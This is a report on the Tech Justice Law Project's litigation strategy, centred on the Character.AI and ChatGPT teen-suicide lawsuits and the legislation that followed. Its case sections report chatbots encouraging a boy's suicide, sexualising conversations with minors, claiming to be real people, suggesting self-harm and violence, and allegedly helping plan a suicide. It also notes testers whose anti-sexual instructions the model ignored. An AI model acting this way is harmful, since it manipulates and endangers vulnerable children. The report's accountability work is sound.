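# The Tech Justice Law Project's strategy of changing AI products through lawsuits

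## Why the founder turned from tech policy to the courts, 2018–2023

The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) is a US non-profit that brings and supports lawsuits to make technology companies, above all the makers of AI chatbots, redesign harmful products. Meetali Jain, a human rights and civil rights lawyer, founded it in 2023. It started as a project of another non-profit, Campaign for Accountability, according to its *Job Description* for student externs. It is now a separate registered charity and usually calls itself Tech Justice Law. Its *Donate* page lists individual donors and philanthropic foundations as its supporters and rules out money from technology companies, their foundations and their trade associations. Its *Meet Our Team* page lists seven people, only one of them titled litigation counsel, as well as a board of three and six outside advisers.

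TJLP's theory of change, or its account of how its work will produce the results it wants, depends on strategic litigation. This means bringing or supporting a case to change law, policy or company conduct as well as to win for the client. Jain adopted this approach after several years of trying to persuade companies directly and then trying to get laws passed.

### The legal background

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products or missing warnings. It developed around physical goods, and lawyers now apply it to software through what this report calls a design claim. In a design claim, the plaintiff alleges that the harm came from how a company built or released a product rather than from particular content the product carried.

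The distinction matters because of Section 230, a US statute that protects online services from most liability for content supplied by others. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, gives companies another defence. Companies usually raise both in a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case early because the alleged facts, even if true, would not support a claim. In its introduction to an episode with Jain, the podcast Computer Says Maybe gave these defences as a main reason so many suits against large technology firms end before trial.

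A plaintiff who survives that motion reaches discovery, when each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other. A plaintiff who wins may get money or injunctive relief, a court order that requires a party to do something or stop doing it. Someone who is not a party to a case can submit a written argument to the court, called an amicus brief. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue companies on behalf of the public.

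### Assam, 2018–2019

Jain began her career representing detainees the US government accused of terrorism after the September 11, 2001 attacks. In 2017, she started working on disinformation as campaign and legal director of the online activism network Avaaz. Her fullest account of what followed is a podcast interview, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain* (2025), in which she gives the most weight to what happened in Assam, a state in north-east India.

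In August 2019 the Indian government left nearly two million people in Assam, most of them Muslims, off a list of citizens. Avaaz was then studying Facebook posts about them. It reviewed 800 posts related to Assam, and those that attacked Bengali Muslims, for instance as "pigs" and "terrorists", had drawn at least 5.4 million views, BuzzFeed News reported in *Facebook Failed The Rohingya In Myanmar*. The precedent was Myanmar, where state-led violence had driven out 700,000 Rohingya in 2017 and where the United Nations later described Facebook as a useful tool for people spreading hate.

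Avaaz reported 213 of the posts and comments to Facebook. By September 2019 the company had removed only 96 of them, or 45 per cent. Jain, speaking from memory about this and similar work in other countries, put the usual share removed at perhaps a third.

Facebook told BuzzFeed News that some of what Avaaz flagged did not break its rules, so part of the gap was a disagreement about what those rules prohibited. A spokesman also said that the company was removing 65 per cent of hate speech worldwide before anyone reported it, according to The Daily Star's *Facebook a ‘megaphone for hate’*. Avaaz wanted Facebook to translate its community standards into Assamese and set up a moderation team that knew the region's language and history. VICE News' *Facebook Has Become a Megaphone for Hate Against Muslims in India* reported that the company had Assamese speakers among its moderators but would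 not say how many, and Avaaz said that Facebook had refused to set up the team.

Facebook offered Avaaz "trusted partner" status, under which Avaaz would help with content moderation. Jain found this "kind of ridiculous". A handful of campaigners would do unpaid work for one of the richest companies in the world, which would still decide what to do with the results. She later called negotiating with such companies "a fool's errand".

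A later event, which Jain does not cite in the interview, supports her reading. In 2019 the company, now called Meta, commissioned an independent assessment of its role in spreading hate speech in India. It released a few extracts in July 2022 and told Human Rights Watch (2022) that it had no plans to publish more. Again, the company made a voluntary commitment and then decided how much of it to carry out.

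### The case against voluntary commitments

In 2021 Jain moved to Reset Tech, where she worked mainly on US technology law and policy. She has described that period as frustrating. Industry lobbyists defeated bills in Congress and the state legislatures before they reached a final vote, whichever party held the presidency. When a bill passed, industry immediately sued to have it declared unconstitutional. She also complained that international human rights standards, which she values, are "soft law" that nobody can enforce against a company.

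Put together, her reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Companies act on complaints from outside, and on their own promises, only as far as they choose to.
2. International human rights standards cannot force them to go further.
3. New statutes could force them, but lobbying stops most bills and lawsuits hold up the rest.
4. Courts can already force them, under law that exists now.

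The conclusion is that a group with limited means should put its effort into the courts.

Jain states the first three more or less outright and implies the fourth, which two of her remarks in the interview help explain. She says that lawyers for The Gambia, which is suing Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice, sought Facebook's internal records and, as she understands it, got some of them in an out-of-court settlement. Legal compulsion produced documents that a polite request might not have. She also likes the idea of a statutory "duty of care", a general obligation on companies towards the people who use their products, but thinks it is unlikely to become law. Some litigators have told her that it may not be needed, since existing law already places a duty on companies towards their consumers, possibly a stronger one than a legislature would write.

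The argument's evidence from Assam is narrow because it covers only one company and users who had little commercial or political influence over it. Facebook also acted without legal compulsion when it banned 20 organisations and individuals in Myanmar, including the head of the armed forces, after the UN report of August 2018. But the bans came a year after the Rohingya had fled. This suggests a more careful version of the first premise, that voluntary action tends to come late and the company can withdraw it.

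The argument depends more on the fourth premise, which has less support. Companies that can outspend reformers on lobbyists can also outspend them on lawyers. Litigation would not work just because negotiation and legislation had failed, and in 2023 Jain had no record of her own cases to cite.

TJLP still uses soft law. Tech Justice Law announced that its litigation counsel had testified before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in August 2026. That summer it joined other groups in a brief that raised international law in a US court, in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, according to Tech Justice Law's *Defending Human Rights and Promoting Transnational Solidarity*. The brief is closer to Jain's own reasoning, since it brings a standard that nobody can enforce before a judge who can act on it.

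### Design rather than content

The work in India also shaped Jain's view of what a lawsuit should attack. Avaaz staff compiled spreadsheets of hateful posts and sent them to Facebook, which took some down, but new ones appeared. Jain compares this to Whack-a-Mole. She objects partly because each removal deals with one post and the supply of posts has no limit, while changing the system that decides which posts spread affects everything it handles. She therefore advises campaigners to target design even in countries whose laws leave more room to regulate content.

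United States law also discourages complaints about content, which face obstacles under Section 230 and the First Amendment. Jain told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that some Supreme Court justices had hinted, in a case a couple of years earlier, that algorithmic amplification might not have full First Amendment protection.

This approach predates TJLP. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Carrie Goldberg Has Learned from Suing Big Tech*, the firm of Goldberg, a New York lawyer who now sits on TJLP's advisory board, sued the dating app Grindr in 2017, arguing that a dangerous design, and not only a user's behaviour, had caused the harm. By the time Jain set up TJLP, some courts had begun to accept such claims. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points to *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 federal appeals ruling, and to two 2023 decisions, one in the large federal litigation over teenagers'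 addiction to social media and one on Facebook's ad delivery system. In each, the claims went forward even though third-party content had played some part in the events.

The main objection is that "design" can be stretched to cover speech. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns that if courts treat decisions about recommending, ranking or presenting speech as mere design, plaintiffs gain an ever broader way around the First Amendment, which would also apply to generative AI. This worry is serious because newspaper editors also rank and present speech, and nobody would call a front page a product defect. Digital-rights advocates reply that a feed built from surveillance of a user's behaviour expresses nothing, an argument the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) has made in court in defence of a California law. The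 strength of the objection therefore depends largely on the feature at issue. Ordering posts in a feed is much closer to editorial judgment than omitting a safety warning is.

### Industry challenges to state laws

Jain's claim that legislation is blocked can be checked against the state laws that did pass, and California provides the longest record. In 2022 it enacted the Age Appropriate Design Code Act, which requires companies to design their services with children's privacy in mind. NetChoice, a lobbying group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the law, and in 2023 federal judge Beth Labson Freeman issued a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while a case continues (Miller, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024, *Reviewing Amicus Briefs Filed in Appeal of California Age Appropriate Design Code*). She ruled against the law again in March 2025, a ruling Tech Justice Law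 called erroneous. In June 2025, nearly three years after the law passed, California's attorney general was still defending it on appeal.

A second California law did better in court. The Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which restricts addictive feeds for minors, became law in September 2024, and NetChoice sued that November, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, EPIC, and 18 Law & Technology Scholars File Amicus Brief* (2025). In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed California to restrict such feeds. Tech Justice Law welcomed the ruling on its *Protecting Our Freedom to Think* page. TJLP had filed a brief supporting California, but the state's own lawyers argued the case, so the result is weak evidence of TJLP's effect.

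Litigation over the Act continued after that ruling, and by March 2026 TikTok, Meta and Google had each brought a new suit against it, EPIC reported. The industry group TechNet filed briefs in similar cases between NetChoice and the attorneys general of Mississippi, in October 2025, and Arkansas, in January 2026.

So Jain was right that industry quickly sues over these laws. Her claim that any legislation would be defeated before the finish line was too strong, because one state passed two such laws in about two years and won an important appeal over one of them. It would be fairer to call the legislative route slow and uncertain.

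The opposition also extends beyond industry. ITIF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), filed in support of NetChoice against the design code, lists trade groups but also the First Amendment Coalition and The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people. Biometric Update's *Opposition to California age verification law makes allies of Big Tech, non-profits* also found that digital-rights groups had criticized the code. Some of the resistance that Jain attributes to lobbying comes from people who think these laws would restrict lawful speech.

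The record strengthens her conclusion, because people who prefer legislation also need good litigators if every important statute ends up before a judge. Her own account only touches on this point.

### Supporting other people's cases

The Tech Justice Law Project did not bring its own suits for some time. It first set out to find cases already brought by private lawyers or state attorneys general, connect them with experts, and file amicus briefs giving judges the views of other affected people. An early version of its website, *Protecting Our Rights in a Digital Age*, also lists building a community of litigators, working with academics on new legal ideas, collecting case materials and bringing law students into the field.

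The California design code was an early test. In December 2023 TJLP helped more than 60 experts and advocacy groups submit amicus briefs defending the law, according to Accountable Tech's *Broad Group of Advocates and Experts File Amicus Briefs* (2023). Attorneys general from 21 states and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, filed briefs on the same side. TJLP filed another brief in December 2024 for design researchers, and one in June 2025 with a technology policy centre at Princeton and 11 design specialists, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, CITP, and 11 Design Scholars and Practitioners File Amicus Brief* (2025). The choice of signatories follows from Jain's preference for design claims, because a judge deciding whether a feature is speech or engineering can use an explanation from people who build such features.

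TJLP works with the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Neely Center at the University of Southern California to prepare materials for litigators. The institute's *Platform Design Litigation* divides the work by stage of a case. For complaints, the partners gather evidence that ties particular design features to harm. For discovery, they work on how to obtain and use a platform's data, since the company starts with nearly all the information. For remedies, they develop principles for court orders that would lead to real design changes and continuing oversight. The institute and TJLP also helped build a public tracker of technology lawsuits and enforcement actions, described in the institute's *Tracking Tech-Related Litigation*.

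TJLP's allies fall into three groups. Private plaintiffs' firms represent injured people and have the staff to run many cases at once. The most important of these for TJLP is the Social Media Victims Law Center. The two filed suits together against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June and July 2026, according to Tech Justice Law. Digital-rights groups such as EPIC contribute expertise in privacy and constitutional law. Besides the brief on addictive feeds, EPIC and TJLP filed one together in June 2025 in the federal social media addiction litigation. State attorneys general have public authority and investigative powers that no charity has, and TJLP wrote several of its briefs to help California's attorney general. An organisation of seven people has obvious reasons to work with allies, but doing so makes its influence hard to measure, because the credit for an effective supporting brief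 goes largely to someone else.

In December 2025 TJLP co-hosted a meeting of technology litigators in Cape Town, South Africa, which it called the first annual Global Tech Litigation Convening. Tech Justice Law says the meeting's purpose was to coordinate, build networks and share knowledge. Jain had worked in the South African legal system for years, and she suspects that some of the most interesting rulings against technology companies will come from outside the United States and Europe. Her leading example is Kenya, where the High Court allowed a US$2.4 billion suit against Meta to proceed in April 2025 over Facebook's role in hate and violence in Ethiopia, as Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer in the case, explained in CIVICUS's *The Algorithm Increases Harmful Content's Reach* (2025). The plaintiffs could sue there because a Kenyan contractor had moderated Meta's content for the region. Jain expected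 one of the lawyers from that case to attend and hoped to learn how they had brought it.

At home, the plan to stay in the background had lasted only about a year. In 2024 Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had died by suicide after long use of an AI chatbot, called Jain looking for a lawyer.

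## The first chatbot death lawsuit and the three-part method, 2024 to mid-2025

Garcia first contacted Jain in May 2024, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). She emailed on a Friday afternoon, about two months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died, and Jain phoned her back. In *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), a podcast episode from the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, Jain recalled knowing within minutes that this was the case TJLP had been expecting. Public debate about AI had mostly concerned hypothetical harms. Jain and her colleagues were waiting for a concrete one, and they expected the victim to be a child because children are among the most vulnerable users.

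On October 22, 2024, TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in federal court in Orlando, Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people message chatbots that play characters. The other defendants were its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The founders had developed chatbots at Google, but Google declined to release the chatbots, and in 2021 the two men left to start their own company. In August 2024 Google rehired both men and licensed their company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

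Sewell began using the app in April 2023. By Garcia's account, he became attached to a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*, spent more time alone and quit his school basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. On February 28, 2024, a few days after his parents had taken away his phone, he found the phone and exchanged last messages with the chatbot, which encouraged him to "come home" to it. He died by suicide soon afterwards, aged 14. Jain has acknowledged that other things in Sewell's life may have played a part, which matters legally because Garcia would have had to prove at trial that the app caused his death.

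### From a conversation to a design claim

In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Garcia (2024) based her argument on who produced the chatbot's words rather than on their content. Users write the posts on social media, whereas Character.AI's own large language model (LLM), a system trained to generate text, writes every reply on its app. Garcia's lawyers therefore called the app an "information content provider", Section 230's term for whoever creates content, and said that her claims arose from the company's own activities.

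Users create many of the characters, but Garcia's lawyers alleged that these characters still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. Jain said on the podcast that her team tested this by setting up characters with explicit instructions to avoid anything sexual, and that the model still produced sexual text within minutes.

The next step was to connect the replies to choices the company had made. Garcia's lawyers pointed to simulated stutters and "uhm"s, moving dots that imitate a person typing, and messages stating that the characters were real people. They also listed features the company had left out, including age checks and ways to report problems and exclude indecent content. Jain said that in the conversations her team could see, talk of suicide never triggered a message directing Sewell to help.

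The lawyers also alleged that a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost, because harm alone does not make a design defective. They argued that the risk was foreseeable because Google employees had warned years earlier that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. They also alleged that the app's maker had warned neither children nor parents of the dangers, and Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about them.

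These allegations supported claims of negligence and of strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Garcia also sued for wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Her claim of negligence per se, which treats the breach of a protective statute as negligence in itself, relied on statutes about the sexual abuse of minors. Jain conceded that none of them was written with chatbots in mind. Her team included the claim anyway, in keeping with the principle in Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* that conduct illegal for a human should not become immune because software carries it out.

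Garcia sought an unspecified amount of money and more safety measures, Courthouse News reported, and she wanted the companies to stop using her son's data to train their products. Jain wanted companies across the industry to install safeguards before launch, and she raised the idea of a moratorium on chatbots for under-18s. She also mentioned disgorgement, which makes a company give up what it gained improperly, but left open whether this would mean destroying the model, retraining it or removing the data. A court could impose such orders only on the defendants, so any wider effect depended on how other companies reacted.

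### The order of May 2025

The defendants moved to dismiss in January 2025, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred the whole suit and that Character.AI was not a product. Judge Anne Conway ruled on the motion on May 21 in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). The order never mentions Section 230, so the case produced no ruling on whether Section 230 protects chatbots. Still, getting past a motion to dismiss without a fight over it was useful to TJLP.

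Florida's strict liability rule covers only products, and the defendants said the app was a service. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and they disagree about whether apps are products. Conway drew on a 2022 Florida decision that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a case where the plaintiff blamed the app for distracting a driver. She classified the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide in Garcia's allegations as content, and the human mannerisms and the lack of age checks and reporting tools as design. She ruled that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app".

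The mannerisms fit this division badly because an "uhm" is both a design choice and part of the text. Law professor Eric Goldman calls the division illusory in his commentary on the ruling, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That is true of the "uhm" but not of a missing reporting button, which a judge can assess without reading any conversations.

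On free speech, Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once allowed a beer seller to do for young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She found that the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. She also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 social media case, *Moody v. NetChoice*, which asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to an AI tool.

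Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let Garcia proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of it, because Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to the model and supplied computing power the product needed. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, and Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its earlier model could plausibly show it. Goldman notes that Conway could not yet consider any evidence that the companies had since fixed those problems.

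Garcia dropped Alphabet from the case. The founders disputed the Florida court's jurisdiction over them, and Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that point before they could object again. Conway ruled on the other contested claims as follows.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Survived | By releasing the app, the defendants created a foreseeable risk that they could control. |
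| Negligence per se | Survived | Neither side argued in any detail whether the messages amounted to simulated sexual activity. |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have acted on a warning. |
| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Garcia alleged that her son believed the characters were real. |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | The defendants may have gained unfairly from his fees and data, though Google is liable only for a direct benefit. |
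| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The defendants' conduct involved no physical contact, and they directed it at Sewell rather than at his mother. |

The surviving claims could go to discovery, but Garcia had not yet shown that the app was defective or that it caused her son's death. The parties settled before a jury could decide. The trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts. Camille Carlton, policy director of the Center for Humane Technology, pointed out on the podcast that product liability law varies by state, so a similar case elsewhere might end differently.

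The plaintiff's side claimed somewhat more than Conway had decided. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) called the decision historic and said that she had reached the core issue of whether the LLM is a defective product, but did not mention that she had limited the product claims to defects in the app. Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* says she pierced the corporate veil, meaning that she held the founders answerable for their company, but she had only left that possibility open.

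### The right to hear a chatbot

Character Technologies argued that the public has a right to receive speech regardless of its source, according to Bomboy (2025) in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. It avoided arguing that a machine has rights. On this view, a damages award would punish one company and also restrict what everyone else may read. In AEI's *Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots*, Clay Calvert, a legal scholar at the think tank, put the number of affected users at more than 20 million.

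The argument has respectable precedents. According to AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the Supreme Court has protected drug-price information because buyers had a right to know it, and has also protected communist propaganda mailed from abroad. A patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis has a similar interest in the answer. The company also cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. FIRE, a free-speech group, backed the company's request for an immediate appeal. Its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* says the First Amendment has barred such claims against other media for decades.

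Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, citing a case about a talking cat. But *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that the case settled only the cat's rights, not the rights of people who wanted to hear it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which filed a brief in the case jointly with the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that if chatbot output had no free-speech protection at all, government officials could ban chatbots that criticise them. The center's Becca Branum called Conway's ruling a "punt" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

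Jain and Carlton answered the company in an opinion article for Mashable, which also appeared as Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI legal argument could open Pandora's Box of free speech rights* (2025). They argued that a right to listen requires a speaker who means to express something, and that an LLM's output has no such speaker because the LLM strings words together by probability. In their view, the company was using its users' rights to indirectly gain protection that the output did not deserve. They added that a win for the company would be a first step toward legal personhood for AI. This last point is weak because the company had based its argument on the rights of human users.

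Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, joined Jain on the podcast in July 2025 to discuss the case. Lessig (2021), *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, argues that free-speech law should not cover sufficiently sophisticated machine speech. But according to a summary by the legal scholar Peter Salib, Lessig thinks that applying ordinary doctrine unthinkingly would probably protect AI output, and that this is a reason to rethink the doctrine. His essay therefore helps Jain's side more as an argument for changing the law than as an account of what a trial judge must do now. Conway agreed with the defendants that the intent test Garcia's lawyers proposed comes from cases about conduct, though she still thought that speech has to be expressive.

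Garcia's two arguments are also in tension. Her design claim depends on the company having deliberately made its chatbots sound human, while her free speech reply depends on the output having no human intention behind it. Both can be true if the company chose how its chatbots speak but not any particular message. Still, EFF argues that developers make expressive choices when they shape a model, and that is hard to dismiss when the plaintiff herself has described those choices at length.

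TJLP may not need to win this dispute outright. *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a legal commentary in Reason, treats chatbot output as expression but accepts Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it. If that is correct, a plaintiff could lose the argument that chatbot output isn't speech and still keep her claims about missing age checks, though she would lose the claims that depend on what the chatbot wrote.

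### The three-part method

Jain said in November 2024 that the litigation would move "in tandem with" public dialogue, a narrative about the case, and conversations with legislators and regulators. Garcia, herself a lawyer, had come to Jain with the same idea. Carlton described a feedback loop in which cases change public opinion and policymakers respond to the public's concern. The chain below is a reconstruction from these and other statements by TJLP and its partners.

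1. **The case.** A lawsuit turns a private loss into a harm the law recognises, with a named product, a responsible company and a claim that courts already understand.
2. **Publicity.** The client's story makes the harm known to parents, voters and other people who have suffered it.
3. **Testimony.** Clients and their lawyers take the story, and the evidence behind it, to lawmakers.

Companies then face possible damages, new laws and a worse reputation all at once, and redesigning the product becomes cheaper than leaving it alone.

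The parts can overlap, and the second and third do not require a verdict. When Garcia testified to the Senate in September 2025, the exhibits to Garcia (2025) included her amended complaint and the company's motion to dismiss, which gave legislators a defence written for a judge. The method's weakness is that each part depends on people TJLP does not control. A judge may dismiss the case, reporters may lose interest, or a company may decide that paying a few families costs less than changing its product.

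Jain took part of this approach from campaigns about social media, in which bereaved parents and affected children spoke out together. Jain said Garcia went public mainly to warn other parents, and Garcia has since set up a foundation to do so. On the day of the announcement, the Tech Justice Law Project gave reporters Jain's statement that "the platform itself is the predator", along with photographs of Garcia and her son.

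That line shows a problem with using clients' stories this way. The sexual messages and the chatbot's last replies get the most attention, but they are content, which is the weakest part of the case after Conway's ruling. The missing age check is a safer basis for a claim but a less interesting news story.

The Center for Humane Technology, a consultant to the legal team, researched the app's design and taught the lawyers how the technology worked. It then explained the case to the public in terms of design. On the November podcast, Carlton described chatbots that claimed to have just had dinner, and said the product could work without such claims. The centre made several episodes about the case, including one on Sewell's story and the one with Lessig, and presented its analysis to the European Commission and a conference for state attorneys general. By June 2025 it had counted more than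 150 media reports, in outlets as different as *The New York Times*, *People* and Fox News Radio.

The centre also says that the chatbot bills introduced in seven states in the 2025 session directly reflected changing public narratives, which cases like Garcia's had spurred. The timing fits, but the centre was working for the plaintiff's side, and it offers no statement from any bill's sponsor and no comparison with what states would have done otherwise. The number of media reports is better evidence that the publicity reached people than the number of bills is that it influenced legislators.

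It is also unclear whether the lawsuit caused the company's early changes. Character Technologies announced suicide prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. A coincidence seems unlikely, although the company may have been preparing them already. The app's age rating had risen from 12 to 17 before the suit. Jain guessed that the Google deal had prompted the company to clean up, and Carlton suspected bad press, but neither credited the lawsuit.

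TJLP widened the campaign before Conway's decision. In December 2024, it and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought a similar case in Texas over alleged harm to two other minors, as AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts. In January 2025, it joined two youth and technology groups in asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika, another companion chatbot, according to Tech Justice Law. The publicity also brought in potential clients. Jain estimated in July 2026 that around 250 people had contacted her organisation about chatbot harms since Garcia's first email.

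## Testimony, new laws and company changes, mid-2025 to January 2026

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. TJLP and the plaintiffs' firm Edelson PC represented the family, with technical help from the Center for Humane Technology, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). Adam had first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents alleged that it became his confidant, discussed suicide with him for weeks and helped him plan his death. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines wanted OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over minors' accounts and end any conversation about methods of suicide.

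TJLP's name soon disappeared from the case. On October 22 the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, which could raise the damages, according to TIME (2025). The cover of the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues lists only Edelson PC's lawyers. A week later TJLP named two other parents, but not Raine, as the clients who had testified to the Senate that autumn. Neither document gives a reason for the change. TJLP helped start the case, but Edelson PC will have contributed more to any later result.

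### The Senate hearing

On September 16, 2025, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned five witnesses about chatbots (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Three were parents whose lawsuits TJLP had helped bring: Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and a mother from East Texas who testified as Jane Doe. Doe's family was one of those in the Texas case of December 2024. She said that her son, who has autism, began cutting himself after a Character.AI chatbot introduced the idea. Chatbots on the app had also described killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

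The parents asked for different things. Doe wanted safety testing and outside certification before release, and the right to sue in open court. Garcia wanted companies to publish their research and to use age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Raine wanted OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used, unless it could guarantee safety. He called parental controls a bare minimum because he did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to his son either.

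Raine also argued that OpenAI could have prevented the conversations, since ChatGPT already shut down some politically sensitive ones. Doe made a similar point in written answers, signed by Jain and by Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, that the Senate Judiciary Committee published afterwards. She wrote that developers already detect and block output that might infringe copyright because infringement carries legal risk, while self-harm so far does not.

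This applies TJLP's theory of change to a single feature. The comparison shows that blocking is technically possible, but it understates what companies were already doing. Senator Amy Klobuchar noted that ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times. OpenAI had built a safeguard, but the Raines complained that the conversation continued after it.

### Arbitration and the chat logs

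Doe's case had spent most of the previous year in arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator replaces the judge. Character.AI's terms of service, which her son had supposedly agreed to when he was 15, required arbitration. In her written testimony, Doe (2025) said the company had made clear that refusing to arbitrate would mean years of appeals. The family therefore agreed to it, hoping for a quick decision on whether the arbitration clause applied to a child.

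By her account, the company then delayed paying the arbitrator's fees and made her son give a deposition while he was living in a mental health facility, and its lawyers questioned him for about ten minutes. The arbitrator eventually decided the clause did not bind him. A federal magistrate judge let the court case resume in October 2025, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

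The family won on this point, but the dispute delayed their case by ten months. Doe noted that the Texas court is known for moving quickly to discovery, the stage TJLP most needs to reach. She asked Congress to ban forced arbitration in cases about AI and minors. She added that most states already refuse to enforce such contracts against children, so a ban would mainly save families the time it takes to prove this.

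The detail that most angered the senators, a $100 figure, is less certain. Doe's statement described a contract that capped the company's liability at $100. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, called this an offer of "a hundred bucks", and she agreed with him. Ars Technica's *After child’s trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* reports that Character.AI denied offering her $100 or ever claiming such a limit in her case. Jain replied by pointing to the company's terms. Those terms support Doe's original description of a cap, but they don't show that the company invoked it or offered her $100.

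Garcia testified that her lawyers had read her son's last messages and cited them in court filings, but that she could not see them because Character Technologies called them confidential trade secrets. The company told Ars Technica that it had never denied her access to the logs. Whoever was right, discovery is a limited way to make documents public, because a company can hand them over on terms that keep them from the public and even from the client.

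### Bills in Congress and the states

Several senators tied the testimony to their own bills. Richard Blumenthal rejected Character.AI's defence that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. He and Marsha Blackburn also promoted the Kids Online Safety Act, which had passed the Senate 91 to 3 before it stalled in the House. The bill's history fits Jain's complaint that popular bills fail before becoming law.

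The bill closest to TJLP's approach was the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Judge Conway had decided whether AI systems are products only in part, and only for Garcia's case; the bill would settle the question by statute. Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced it on September 29, and it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025).

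When the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) endorsed the AI LEAD Act, it said the bill "builds from the powerful testimonies" of its clients. It is doubtful that the bill originated in that testimony, because Durbin named it and described its main provision in his opening remarks, before any parent had spoken. The earlier lawsuits may still have influenced the drafting, and the testimony gave the bill's sponsors a reason to act that month. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* lists TJLP as one of 12 endorsers.

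The table below sets out the main bills. Its last column draws partly on Tech Justice Law's dated list of its AI safety work from July to October 2025.

| Bill | Main effect | Progress | TJLP's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Would let people harmed by AI systems sue under product liability law | Introduced September 29, 2025, and sent to committee | Endorsed it; clients testified at the hearing where Durbin previewed it |
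| GUARD Act (federal) | Would bar AI companions for minors | Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on October 28, 2025 | None listed |
| SB 243 (California) | Requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have a suicide protocol; lets injured users sue | Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025 | None listed |
| AB 1064 (California) | Would have barred companion chatbots for minors if they could foreseeably cause certain harms | Newsom vetoed it the same day | None listed |
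| Two children's online safety bills (Georgia) | Would reduce online risks to children | Senators filed them in February 2026 | Testified to the committee whose recommendations they follow |

In California, Newsom signed the milder bill, SB 243, and vetoed the stricter one, which he thought might keep minors from using chatbots altogether. SB 243 creates a right to sue, which fits TJLP's method. Garcia, a TJLP client, publicly supported the bill, but her support is weak evidence that her lawyers shaped it.

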